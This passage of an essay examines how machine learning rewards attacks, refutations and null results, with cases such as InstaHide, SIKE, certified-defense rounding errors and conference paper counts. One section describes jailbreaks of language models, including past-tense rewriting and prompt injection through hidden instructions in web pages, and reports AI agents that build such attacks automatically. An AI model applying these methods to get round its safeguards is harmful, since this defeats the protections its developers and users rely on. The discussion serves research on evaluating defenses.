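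Sanjeev Arora, the senior author of the InstaHide paper, responded that InstaHide "was never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA". Carlini called this moving the goalposts. Arora's co-author Zhao Song told Schultz that "a secure system is not something that you can break or not break", and that what matters is how quickly someone can break it and with what results. He has a point, since cryptographers also measure security by how much work the best attack takes. But a claim about how much work an attack takes can be breakable too. If the paper had stated that recovering a picture to a similarity of 0.7 would cost at least a million dollars, this attack would have broken that claim.

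The contest also lacked a neutral judge, because its organizers had invented the method and held the original pictures. According to Carlini, his team submitted a solution on November 8 and the code two days later, but the organizers posted the entry only in early December, after he had complained publicly. But they had told the prize committee about the attack before the committee made the award.

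Once the target was definite, other researchers could continue in the usual way. In *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found that data augmentation, or randomly altering training pictures, easily defeated the 2020 attack, and they then broke the augmented version.

### Defenses with a proof

A certified defense returns a label for a picture along with a radius R, and guarantees that no change of length R or less will alter the label. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which chooses between two labels according to whether w·x + b is positive or negative. Its certified radius is the distance from x to the boundary between the labels,

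R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), the score is 10 and the length of w is 5, so R = 10/5 = 2. If the proof is correct, an attacker can't find a counterexample at a distance of less than 2 from x. To break the claim, a critic has to find a mistake in the proof or the code, or argue that the threat model leaves out something important.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked the code. The proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round them, so the computed radius can be slightly too large. To find adversarial examples between the true radius and the computed one, Jin and colleagues moved a picture toward the boundary by almost exactly the computed radius, then tried many neighboring values that differed only in their last digits.

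Jin and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than half the time on random linear classifiers and up to 15% of the time on a neural network for handwritten digits, though the guarantee implies 0%. These rates come from measuring the changes with ordinary computer arithmetic, and they were lower but still above zero with a strict upper bound on the length of each change. Some of the errors were as small as 10⁻¹³, which hardly matters in practice, but the guarantee allowed no exceptions. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius isn't a reliable fix, because the error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues recommend arithmetic that tracks the range of possible rounding errors at every step.

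*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack on the threat model. The attack makes changes that are large in total but hard to see, chosen so that the classifier gives the wrong label with a large certified radius. One altered photograph received a radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. Despite the title, this isn't a break, because the original certificates remain valid, as the paper acknowledges. A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same for nearby inputs, so the attack is a good reason not to treat a large radius as a sign that the label is correct.

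Some certificates hold only with high probability. If a method is allowed to issue a wrong certificate one time in a thousand, a single counterexample does not refute the claim, and a critic would have to show that errors occur more often than that.

### Comparisons between methods

Many claims in machine learning are comparisons. Suppose a paper reports that a new optimizer, A, trains models faster than the usual one, B. Both have settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. If T(A, h) is the number of steps that A needs to reach some target error with settings h, the claim is roughly that

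min over h of T(A, h) < min over h of T(B, h)

on most tasks people care about. A critic might rerun B with better settings and beat the published figure for A. This shows that the comparison was unfair, but A might also improve with more tuning, so the claim could still be true. Neither side can easily prove that it has found the best settings. The new optimizer's supporters can also point to other tasks, or to luck, since two runs with the same settings can differ if they start from different random numbers.

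The paper could instead claim that no settings of B reach the target error within 10,000 steps on one model and dataset. A single run could then disprove the claim. But most readers want to know whether the optimizer will help on their own tasks, which the narrower claim doesn't establish. Checking it can also take a lot of compute, because each run requires training a model again.

### Language-model safety

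Carlini and Tramèr, two of the researchers who broke many of the image defenses, think the move to language models has made matters worse. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, argues that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. One of its main examples is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards.

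"Harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched the model's answer for set phrases, and later ones mostly ask another language model to judge it. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defense that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses. People don't always do better, since someone without the right expertise can't tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

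There is no obvious limit on what an attacker may do to get past a jailbreak defense. In attacks on image classifiers, it makes sense to limit how much the attacker can change a picture, because a large change can alter the correct label. A jailbreak defense is supposed to prevent harmful answers to any prompt, so attackers may use role-play, very long prompts or strings of gibberish, and some threat models let them retrain the model. Some successful attacks are trivial, however, such as supplying a harmful text and asking the model to repeat it.

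Researchers often have poor access too, because companies keep their best models private and update them without notice. Even with full access, finding the worst prompt is difficult because text is made of separate words or pieces of words, which an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts along a gradient. Rando and colleagues report that people still found better attacks than automated methods did.

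Some older problems have also become vaguer. Researchers studying "unlearning" used to aim for a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a particular training example. They now try to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge useful for bioweapons, while keeping the rest of virology, and nobody has defined exactly which knowledge to remove.

Some claims about language models can be broken despite these difficulties. Allowing an unlimited attacker makes a claim easier to break, since a single counterexample refutes the claim that no prompt will produce a certain text. But developers can rarely defend a claim that strong, so they instead report how often attacks succeed on some benchmark, and one more jailbreak hardly changes that rate. Adaptive attacks can still show that a reported rate is far too low, as they did for the 12 defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. It is much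 harder to determine how safe a model is when the known attacks fail.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). They explain that for image classifiers, certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacks give an upper bound. If certificates cover 40 of 100 images and attacks succeed on 30 others, robust accuracy is between 40% and 70%. For language models, useful certificates are much harder to obtain and automated attacks are weak, so the range is very wide.

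They also object to benchmarks that combine different kinds of harm in one score. For example, some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A low score may then reflect a design choice rather than a weakness under attack.

Schwinn and colleagues propose that some studies use much simpler goals. One is to get a model to use slurs that its developers trained it to avoid, which is far easier to detect than harm in general. Another is to train a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden phrase, then test whether an attack can extract the key. Researchers can tell whether the attack succeeded without a judge, and they know in advance that a working prompt exists, so a failure shows that the attack is weak, not that the model is safe. Zhang and colleagues had run the same kind of check on an image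 attack.

### Whether precise problems are the right ones

Some researchers reply that the vague problems are the ones that matter. Rando and colleagues describe this view, which holds that everyone knew tiny pixel changes were a simplified stand-in for real attacks, and that the field has now chosen to face real ones. Schwinn and colleagues add evidence for it. Image classifiers that withstood small pixel changes could still fail when the colors or the weather changed. Rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading language models, and people found this trick, not automated attacks. Real attackers also face filters and monitoring, which a test on a single model leaves out.

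This is a good argument for studying real systems, but it supports attacks more than defenses. Someone who gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous weapon has found a serious problem, even if nobody can define harm in general. But a claim to have fixed the problem covers every prompt, including untried ones, and readers need a definition to test it. Rando and colleagues similarly accept demonstrations on ill-defined problems when the danger is clear and immediate, but want research aimed at scientific understanding to concentrate on precisely defined ones. They ask authors to state which of the two they are doing.

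Researchers have had an exact definition of robustness for images for more than a decade. It let them discover that most proposed solutions didn't work, but they still haven't solved the problem, so we shouldn't expect too much from precision. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* defends the restricted problem by arguing that a model which fails at it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. It isn't clear that this is true of the simplified language tasks. A model trained to hide a key may work quite differently from one trained to refuse dangerous requests, so we might learn little about a model's other safeguards from its failure to protect the key.

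A few realistic problems also have an exact criterion for success. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that a model reads while doing a task. If the instructions are to send an email, anyone can check whether the model sent it. Rando and colleagues consider such tests more rigorous than those that rely on a judge, though extending them to new tasks takes a lot of work and they still run in simulated environments.

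## Why breaking a defense earns academic credit

A precise claim makes a break possible, but it doesn't ensure that other researchers will value one. Several things might explain why they came to value attacks on defenses. Machine learning researchers may have adopted the customs of cryptography and computer security. Attackers may have made their work more useful by breaking many defenses in one paper and drawing a general lesson. Or attack papers may be easier to produce, because an attack has to succeed only once, while a defense has to withstand every attack. Each explanation could be partly true, but they explain different things.

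### Norms from cryptography

Cryptographers publish a new scheme so that others will attack it. They can rarely prove a scheme secure without assuming that some mathematical problem is hard, and they trust such an assumption mainly because years of attempts to overturn it have failed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) relies on this practice to set standards. In 2016 it began a public contest for methods that would resist quantum computers and invited comments on the candidates in each round. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attack removed one candidate, SIKE.

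SIKE let two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel. It used isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves that preserve the addition of points on those curves. Each party picked a secret isogeny from a public starting curve and published the curve it led to. Each also published where the isogeny sent certain points fixed in advance, because the other party needed this to complete the exchange. The scheme was secure only if nobody could work out the secret isogeny from this public information.

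The idea behind SIKE dated from 2011. The best general attack on it took about p^(1/4) steps on an ordinary computer, where p is a large prime number. In the smallest version of SIKE, p has 434 binary digits, so an attacker would have needed around 2¹⁰⁸ steps. NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round on July 5, 2022 (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*). That same month, Castryck and Decru, two researchers at KU Leuven, found a way to recover the isogeny. On July 30, a user called Doge Protocol posted the researchers' result on NIST's public forum (Doge Protocol, 2022, *Key recovery attack on SIDH*). The researchers' program broke the smallest version in about 62 minutes on a single processor core.

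The attack on SIKE used the extra points that each party publishes, and several attempts to patch the scheme failed. SIKE's designers acknowledged the break and advised people to stop using the scheme, and NIST dropped it from the contest. The paper describing the attack won the best-paper award at Eurocrypt 2023, and follow-up attacks received honorable mentions, according to NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy.

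Attacks also mattered when they did not break a candidate completely. BIKE, another fourth-round scheme, occasionally fails to decrypt a message. These failures have to be extremely rare because attackers can exploit them. Researchers found a class of weak keys that raised the average failure rate to at least 1 in 2¹¹⁷, about 2,000 times the permitted 1 in 2¹²⁸. BIKE's designers changed their decoder in response, but NIST chose a similar scheme, HQC, mainly because estimates of its failure rate had stayed stable throughout the contest. Designers whose schemes survive therefore gain from other people's attacks and have a reason to welcome attackers.

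People trained in security brought some of these customs to machine learning. Carlini earned his doctorate under Wagner, who had broken ciphers long before the two of them broke defenses for image classifiers. Carlini (2019) compared tests of these defenses with the way older security fields evaluate theirs in a security conference talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*.

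But machine learning adopted cryptography's customs without its institutions. In the fourth round of its post-quantum standardization process, NIST had only four candidates, a forum where everyone concerned would see an attack, and the power to remove a scheme. Nobody runs a contest to choose a standard defense for image classifiers. A broken defense stays in the conference proceedings, and a researcher who breaks it can't point to a decision that changed as a result.

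### Attacks and defenses by conference

If the customs of security explain the credit, attack papers should be most common at security conferences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, took 16 surveys of AI security and privacy and sorted the papers they cite by main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 at security venues and 1.12 to 1 at AI venues. Individual conferences varied much more:

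| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
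| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |

The explanation fits the security and machine learning conferences well, but not the vision conferences, which have no particular tie to cryptography yet favor attacks more than any security conference does. Zhang suggests that early work on adversarial examples made attacks a central way of studying image classifiers, while defenses had trouble gaining lasting credibility. If so, a field can come to favor attacks through its own experience, without inheriting that preference from cryptography.

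The choice of surveys may also partly explain the surplus of attack papers. One of the 16 covers only black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the model, and it cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. Another covers certified defenses and cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. With duplicates left in, all 16 surveys together cite 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, or 1.40 to 1. Without the survey on black-box attacks the ratio falls to 1.10, and without the one on certified defenses it rises to 1.92, so the overall ratio is rather sensitive to which surveys are included. Zhang also looked at 21 other surveys. In the 15 that allowed a comparison, the ratio averaged 2.15 but ranged from 0.3 to 5.1.

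A bigger problem with using these figures to explain credit is that Zhang counted papers cited in surveys, not all published papers or reviewers' decisions. If a conference receives three attack papers for every defense paper and accepts the same fraction of each, it will publish three times as many attacks without favoring them.

Most of the attack papers also don't break anyone's published defense. The label covers any paper whose main contribution is a way to exploit a weakness, so it includes work on fooling an undefended classifier, copying a company's model, or finding out whether a person's medical record was in the training data. These papers may benefit from the same customs, but a conference could welcome them and still have little interest in refutations of work it has published.

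### Many defenses and one lesson

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers typically don't consider breaking one defense a research contribution. Published attack papers tend instead to identify a new way for defenses to fail and demonstrate it on around ten defenses at once.

The paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that won the 2018 ICML award taught readers about hidden gradients, which was useful even if they didn't care about any of the nine defenses it examined. The main lesson of the 2020 study was that defenders were running adaptive attacks badly. It needed many examples to show this, because one badly tested defense might just be the work of one careless team, and its thirteen are much harder to dismiss.

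The SIKE attack broke only one scheme and its close relatives and still won the top award, so breaking a batch isn't strictly necessary. The attack introduced a new mathematical idea, and its target was close to becoming a standard. A typical defense for image classifiers comes from a single paper and isn't yet in use, so breaking it matters to few people unless they learn something from the attack. The best explanation of prestige, as opposed to mere acceptance, seems to be that researchers reward an attack for what they learn from it or for the importance of its target.

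Carlini's website lists six best-paper awards for attack work, three from ICML, two from USENIX Security and one from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Much of the work he features there attacks systems people were using rather than published defenses. In one project, he and his co-authors recovered hundreds of pieces of training data from the language model GPT-2, including personal information. In another, they bought expired web domains that popular image datasets still linked to, which gave them control over 0.01% of the images in each dataset.

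### The lower bar for attacks

Zhang's explanation is that attack papers have to meet a lower standard than defense papers. Researchers can publish an attack that works on one version of one model under favorable conditions. Reviewers expect a defense to work on many models and datasets and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model much slower or less accurate. A defense that fixes one problem may also worsen another, for instance by making a model more robust but less private.

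Each new language model also gives attackers a new target for old techniques, and they can present the result as a new finding. Attacks can also take fewer resources than defenses. Researchers can work out a neural network's parameters by using ordinary laboratory equipment to measure physical signals from the chip it runs on. Preventing this may require redesigning the chip, which is work for the manufacturer rather than a university group.

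Carlini made a related point in a 2025 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*. Models trained on adversarial examples usually keep 50% to 70% of their accuracy under attack. This is a real achievement for a defender. But an attacker who faces 70% robust accuracy can try four times and will probably succeed at least once. If the attempts are independent, the chance is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76.

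All this helps explain why there are so many attack papers, but it doesn't explain their prestige well, because reviewers don't usually admire a result for being easy to get. It also predicts more attacks than defenses at any conference willing to publish them, whereas Zhang counted slightly more defenses at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Perhaps reviewers there prefer papers that propose a method, as they do in the rest of machine learning, and this preference offsets the attackers' advantage.

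### What a single break earns

Breaking a single defense earns much less academic credit than the field's reputation suggests. Carlini said in the interview that one of his breaks of a defense published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy took "an hour or 2". He has broken many defenses before, and he looks for the pattern that the new one fits. He called this engineering and said he was "not developing new science", so a break that takes an expert a morning may not produce anything a good conference would accept.

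Most defenses against adversarial examples have clearly never faced a serious published attack, though the exact share is uncertain. To build their benchmark, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched about 612,000 preprints from the past ten years and found 1,652 that seemed to concern such defenses. They reported that later analysis had shown just over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective, which is about 2% of that total. The comparison is rough because their automatic filter let in some unrelated papers, and because dozens of the defenses are small variations on adversarial training, so one evaluation can tell us something about many of them.

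One person, Carlini, has also done a large part of the work. The interviewer had heard that he had published more attacks on defenses than the rest of the field combined. Carlini thought this was probably true as of the previous year, but only for defenses of image classifiers and only if one counts every paper he co-wrote. He said that he enjoys breaking defenses and gets to them before other people do, so others don't bother, an explanation that has little to do with rewards.

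After the Sabre affair in 2024, Carlini wrote that hundreds if not thousands of people could now break defenses like Sabre, and that he found it "wild" that dozens of them weren't racing to do so. He has a standing offer to buy dinner for anyone who breaks a defense against adversarial examples published at one of four leading security conferences (the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS) and sends him the attack before he posts his own. The defense must be the paper's main claim, and defenses for malware classifiers or deepfake detectors don't count. He left out machine learning conferences because they accept too many defenses. He also told people not to rush, and said he would probably still buy dinner for a good attack that came after his.

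The offer of a dinner is partly a joke, but it wouldn't make sense if researchers could expect a publication at a top conference for breaking one of these papers. Public criticism may also strain professional relationships. Carlini expected to make no friends by criticizing the paper in public, and several people he respected had tried to talk him out of it. An established researcher risks less by doing this than a doctoral student, whose work the defense's creators may one day review.

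### Whether the field over-rewards attacks

Zhang believes that the field gives attacks too much credit and checks them too loosely. One example comes from federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. Each participant computes a gradient on its own data and sends only that. Attackers have reconstructed training pictures from these gradients, but their attacks are often strongest when each gradient comes from a single picture. Participants normally average over many pictures, which makes reconstruction harder. Zhang also cites a survey of attempts to detect whether a given text was in a language model's training data. According to the survey, many papers reported strong results based on flawed tests.

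These complaints are fair, but they apply mostly to attacks on systems that nobody had claimed to defend, where the attacker can choose a convenient threat model. Someone who breaks a published defense has to accept the threat model stated in the defense paper, and other people can catch the attacker's mistakes, as Fort did with the attack on his own defense.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that poor evaluations have often held back progress, even on simple problems such as resisting small changes to images. If reviewers gave defense papers more credit without checking them better, they would probably get more defenses like Sabre.

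Another reply to Zhang is that a young field should concentrate on attacks, because people can't design good defenses until they know what goes wrong, and a premature defense may only give false confidence. Zhang accepts this for newer topics but not for adversarial examples or model copying, where researchers have spent years studying the threats. Zhang adds that the gap between attack and defense papers widened from 2017 to 2022, whereas it should have narrowed if attacks were just a first stage.

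That last argument is weak because it relies on the difference between two yearly counts. If a field has 12 attack papers and 10 defense papers one year, and 120 and 100 some years later, the gap has grown from 2 to 20 but the ratio is the same. A persistent surplus of attacks could also mean that good defenses are hard to find. More credit might encourage more people to look for them, but researchers have already written well over a thousand papers on the robustness of image classifiers.

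Some would say the shortage is instead in deployment. Companies may have useful unpublished protections, and published defenses often need a lot of engineering before anyone can use them. Zhang replies that private practice doesn't give the field shared knowledge of what works. This seems right, and is probably the best argument for giving defense research more credit. That would mean rewarding people for maintaining a defense, testing it on real systems and reporting the results, which paper counts don't measure. Zhang doesn't say which changes to the incentives would work.

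### When breaking is cheap

Much of this credit depends on attacks being hard for most people. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could do the work. An agent received the paper and code for a defense and had to write a program that produced adversarial examples against it. The benchmark had 51 implementations of real defenses and 24 that experts had rewritten as clean exercises for a course. In the first version, from March 2025, the most successful agent broke 21% of the real defenses. In the final version, from that summer, a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises.

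Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, scoring 75% and 79%, but Sonnet 3.5 broke only 13% of the real defenses and Opus 4 broke 30%. The gap between exercises and real defenses came largely from real research code, which is often messy and badly documented. Breaking one of these implementations doesn't always prove that the original defense is broken, because the benchmark's builders sometimes had to simplify a defense or guess its settings. The figures are also well over a year old and come from an earlier generation of models.

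By March 2026, agents were designing attack methods as well as applying them. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents a library of more than 30 existing attacks on language models, the scores of those attacks, and a program that tested new ones with a fixed amount of computing. The agents repeatedly proposed a method, wrote the code and checked the score, with no person involved. Their attacks outperformed every method in the library at both jailbreaking and prompt injection. Agents that started without the library did much worse. The successful agents were building on published work, as most human researchers do.

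Cryptographers have had a similar experience. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme in a later NIST contest, and on seven of the ten rounds of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reported that the model did most of the research while people directed it and verified the results. The HAWK attack recovered a key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, but only for a small version that the designers had set as a challenge, and HAWK stayed in the contest. The AES attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but remains impractical.

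Neither attack removed a candidate or endangered a product, but cryptographers value partial attacks because they show how much safety margin a scheme has left. AI can also produce results in a scheme's favor. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography at the end of November, one describing new attack methods and three supporting the security of such schemes. Rumors about the attack had circulated for two weeks beforehand, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. Evidently, people still care a great deal about a break when they depend on the target, whether or not a machine found it.

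Routine breaks will probably earn even less credit in the future. Carlini describes his method as going through a list of known patterns until one fits, and agents can now do this kind of work. It earned little credit even when only a few experts could do it. Researchers can still expect credit for developing a new kind of attack, noticing what many failures have in common, and choosing a target that matters. It is less clear how much of that credit will go to the people who direct the agents, particularly as agents take over more of the discovery.

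Attacks that take little effort could also let researchers break defenses before publication. NIST required every team in its contest to summarize the known attacks on its scheme and estimate how much computation each would take. Machine learning conferences could ask authors to run an attack agent on their defense before submitting it, and reviewers could run another. A defense like Sabre would then be unlikely to be published. Nobody would win an award for stopping it, but researchers would be spared months of correcting it.

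## Why refutations and null results earn less elsewhere in machine learning

Someone who breaks a defense can show an image that it fails on. Most critics of machine learning papers have to argue about tuning, statistics or interpretation, and they often get little credit even when they are right.

### Corrections that earned little

The mistuned optimizer comparison involved Sophia, whose developers reported that it trained language models faster than Adam, the usual choice. Keller Jordan posted his objection on Twitter in June 2024. He got no publication from it, and people who read the Sophia paper may never see his post. Jordan is much better known for Muon, an optimizer he developed.

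The evidence against Doc2Vec is even harder to find. The method's second author, Tomas Mikolov, made his remarks in an online discussion, and other complaints are scattered across a question-and-answer site and a forum. In 2023, Raff and Farris collected this evidence in a paper on reproducibility. Readers who follow a citation to the original paper will find no warning there.

In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran published "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too" in Distill, a peer-reviewed online journal. It criticized an influential paper, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", which argued that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data that people can't see. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the critique has 2% as many citations as the original. The comparison is a little unfair, because a paper that introduces a theory will nearly always have more citations than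 a comment on it. A better test would compare the critique with other short follow-ups to the same paper.

Schaeffer and colleagues chose these cases to support their proposal for a refutations track, so the cases don't show what a typical correction earns. They acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce.

### The preference for new methods

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) blame much of the problem on how reviewers judge new methods. Their ICML paper, *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, begins with what they call the usual null hypothesis, that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A study has a negative result if its data don't let researchers reject this hypothesis.

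Karl and colleagues' definition of a negative result covers a new method that fails to beat the best existing ones, which is a null result in the ordinary sense. It also covers studies showing that an established method performs worse than people expected, as many failed replications and some refutations do. They think these studies have better standing and get published more often than reports of a new method that didn't work.

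Conferences ask reviewers to consider novelty, significance and relevance, all of which are hard to measure. An improvement on a benchmark is easy to see, so reviewers use it as a substitute. A researcher who carefully re-implements and compares ten existing methods may help the field, but would have a better chance of getting published by proposing a new one.

A better benchmark score can be a poor guide to usefulness. Karl and colleagues cite a review that found 2,212 studies of machine learning for detecting or assessing COVID-19. The reviewers examined the 62 most promising in detail and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. In several prediction contests on the site Kaggle, the winner's lead was smaller than the random error in the evaluation.

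If researchers seldom publish failures, the literature will make new methods look better than they are. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow and similar problems. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. That leaves about 16 articles that reported beating a strong baseline.

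Psychologists have measured this filter more directly. In a format called Registered Reports, a journal commits to publishing a study before anyone knows the results. Lee reports that 44% of 71 such papers had positive results, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt. Machine learning researchers have tried registering studies in advance, notably at a NeurIPS workshop, but the practice hasn't caught on.

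Some preference for methods that work is reasonable. Karl and colleagues cite another team's count of more than 4,000 new artificial intelligence papers a month in 2023, and nobody has time to read about every idea that failed. They agree that a paper reporting an improvement is likely to have more impact on average, and they don't want negative results to make up most of the literature.

### What a null result proves

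Reviewers also have good reason to distrust null results, because the experiment may have been too weak to detect a real effect. Suppose a new training trick raises accuracy by half a percentage point, while accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a point. A team trains three models with the trick and three without it. By the usual 5% standard, the two averages would have to differ by roughly 1.1 points to be statistically significant, so the team will probably find no significant effect. It would need about 17 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

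Even a large experiment covers only the settings that the team tried. To show that a trick works, a researcher needs one setting h in which it helps:

there is an h such that the trick improves the model.

To show that it doesn't work, the researcher has to establish that

for every h, the trick fails to improve the model.

A researcher who reports that an idea failed, like one who claims that a defense works, could therefore be proved wrong by something nobody has tried yet. The idea may have failed only because the learning rate was wrong or the code had a bug.

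Karl and colleagues reply that positive results can be just as unreliable, since a small improvement may come from lucky settings or a convenient choice of datasets. They want reviewers to demand good experiments for positive and negative results alike. That is fair, but a reader can try the settings behind a reported success and use the method if it works, while a reported failure shows only that one attempt went badly unless the researchers also explain why.

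Lee distinguishes between failures caused by a flawed method, failures in a sound experiment, and failures that could be either. The third kind is probably very common in machine learning, because researchers often abandon an idea after a few disappointing runs. Writing up the failure properly would mean using more computing time on an idea they no longer believe in.

Explaining a failure can earn a lot of credit. Karl and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Yoshua Bengio and others, which explained that networks that read sequences had trouble learning connections between distant items because the gradients shrank toward zero as they passed back through the sequence. Three years later, other researchers designed the long short-term memory network to fix this, and it became a standard tool. Karl and colleagues also count the discovery of adversarial examples, which started a new field, as a negative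 result about an existing method.

They suggest that reviewers of null results look for a surprising result and a thorough analysis of its cause. They also propose reviewing papers in two rounds. Researchers would first submit the idea and the experimental plan, and reviewers would see the results only after making an initial decision. This would stop reviewers from rejecting a good experiment just because of its outcome, though they would still have to judge whether the experiment was strong enough.

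Lee argues that language models have made null results more valuable. Repeating a failed experiment used to be easier than finding out that someone had already tried it, but a model can now search huge numbers of reports. Lee hasn't tested whether access to such reports makes models better at judging research, and accepts that researchers will have little reason to write them unless hiring and promotion committees give them credit.

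### Reviewers and the criticized paper

Much of a refutation's interest comes from its target. Reviewers who have never used the criticized method may not care that it was overrated. Andreas Kirsch found that most of a paper on discarding unhelpful training data reproduced, but one of its techniques did not. He sent his study to Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal that explicitly invites reproducibility work, but according to Schaeffer and colleagues, he still had to push hard against reviewers' indifference.

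Other reviewers are too invested in the paper being criticized. Editors look for reviewers who know the subject, and the people who know it best may have written that paper or built their own work on it. Schaeffer and colleagues think this is less common than indifference, but such a reviewer can hurt a submission more.

Critics also complain that reviewers apply the wrong standard. After a rejection, Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, wrote a blog post accusing most reviewers and editors of "a profound misunderstanding" of the importance of falsification. Researchers whose papers are rejected tend to blame the reviewers, so this isn't strong evidence by itself. But the organizers of the main reproducibility program in machine learning make a similar point in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026). They write that reproducibility studies don't do well when people judge them on novelty,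 because they offer no new architecture, record score or dataset.

Reviewers already had little time to check a paper thoroughly before submissions to ICLR rose from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026. A critic may spend months finding an error and then depend on a reviewer to follow the whole argument in an afternoon.

### What critics pay

Everyone who might have relied on a wrong result benefits from a correction, but the critic does all the work. People who report that their own idea failed may even help their competitors avoid the same dead end. Karl and colleagues mention an economic model in which publishing such failures is better for both society and the competing researchers, as long as the competition isn't winner-take-all.

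In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), a blog post about one of his critiques, Schaeffer writes that questioning published work has "almost no personal upside" and that he hesitated to thank his helpers by name in case it hurt them. His research career began with a failed attempt to reproduce the work on brain-like activity patterns, and people accused him of incompetence and laziness. He submitted his refutation to NeurIPS in 2022 only after his adviser made him leave the lab and he felt he had no future in research.

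NeurIPS accepted the paper. More than a dozen people then told him privately that they had also failed to reproduce the original results. This is one man's account of a painful conflict, but those messages suggest that a good deal of evidence against a prominent result had gone unpublished.

Posting objections online instead of submitting them to peer review creates different problems. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a large following can count for more than a good argument, and that unchecked accusations can unfairly harm honest researchers. The criticized authors can also ignore a post until people lose interest. ICLR lets anyone comment publicly on a submission, but few people see the comments and they don't change the published record.

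### Refutations that won awards

Some refutations have done extremely well. "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice", by Rishabh Agarwal and four colleagues, won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS in 2021. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, for example by playing Atari games. Training is expensive, so researchers often trained each program only a few times and reported a single overall score, without indicating how much it might change if they repeated the experiment.

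Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent papers from the previous six years and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed. They recommended reporting a range of plausible scores and using the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They released free software for doing both.

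In 2023 another NeurIPS award went to "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", by Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. Researchers had reported that language models suddenly acquired certain abilities, such as arithmetic, once they reached some size. Schaeffer and his co-authors argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a correct answer has k tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of getting the entire answer right is roughly

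pᵏ.

If p is the probability that a model gets each token right, its success rate on a five-token answer goes from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59% as p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A graph of these success rates stays nearly flat and then climbs steeply, even though the model improves steadily. Many of the sudden jumps became smooth with scores that gave partial credit. The team also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a suitable score. Defenders of emergence have replied that people often need the whole answer to be right, so a jump in that score can still matter.

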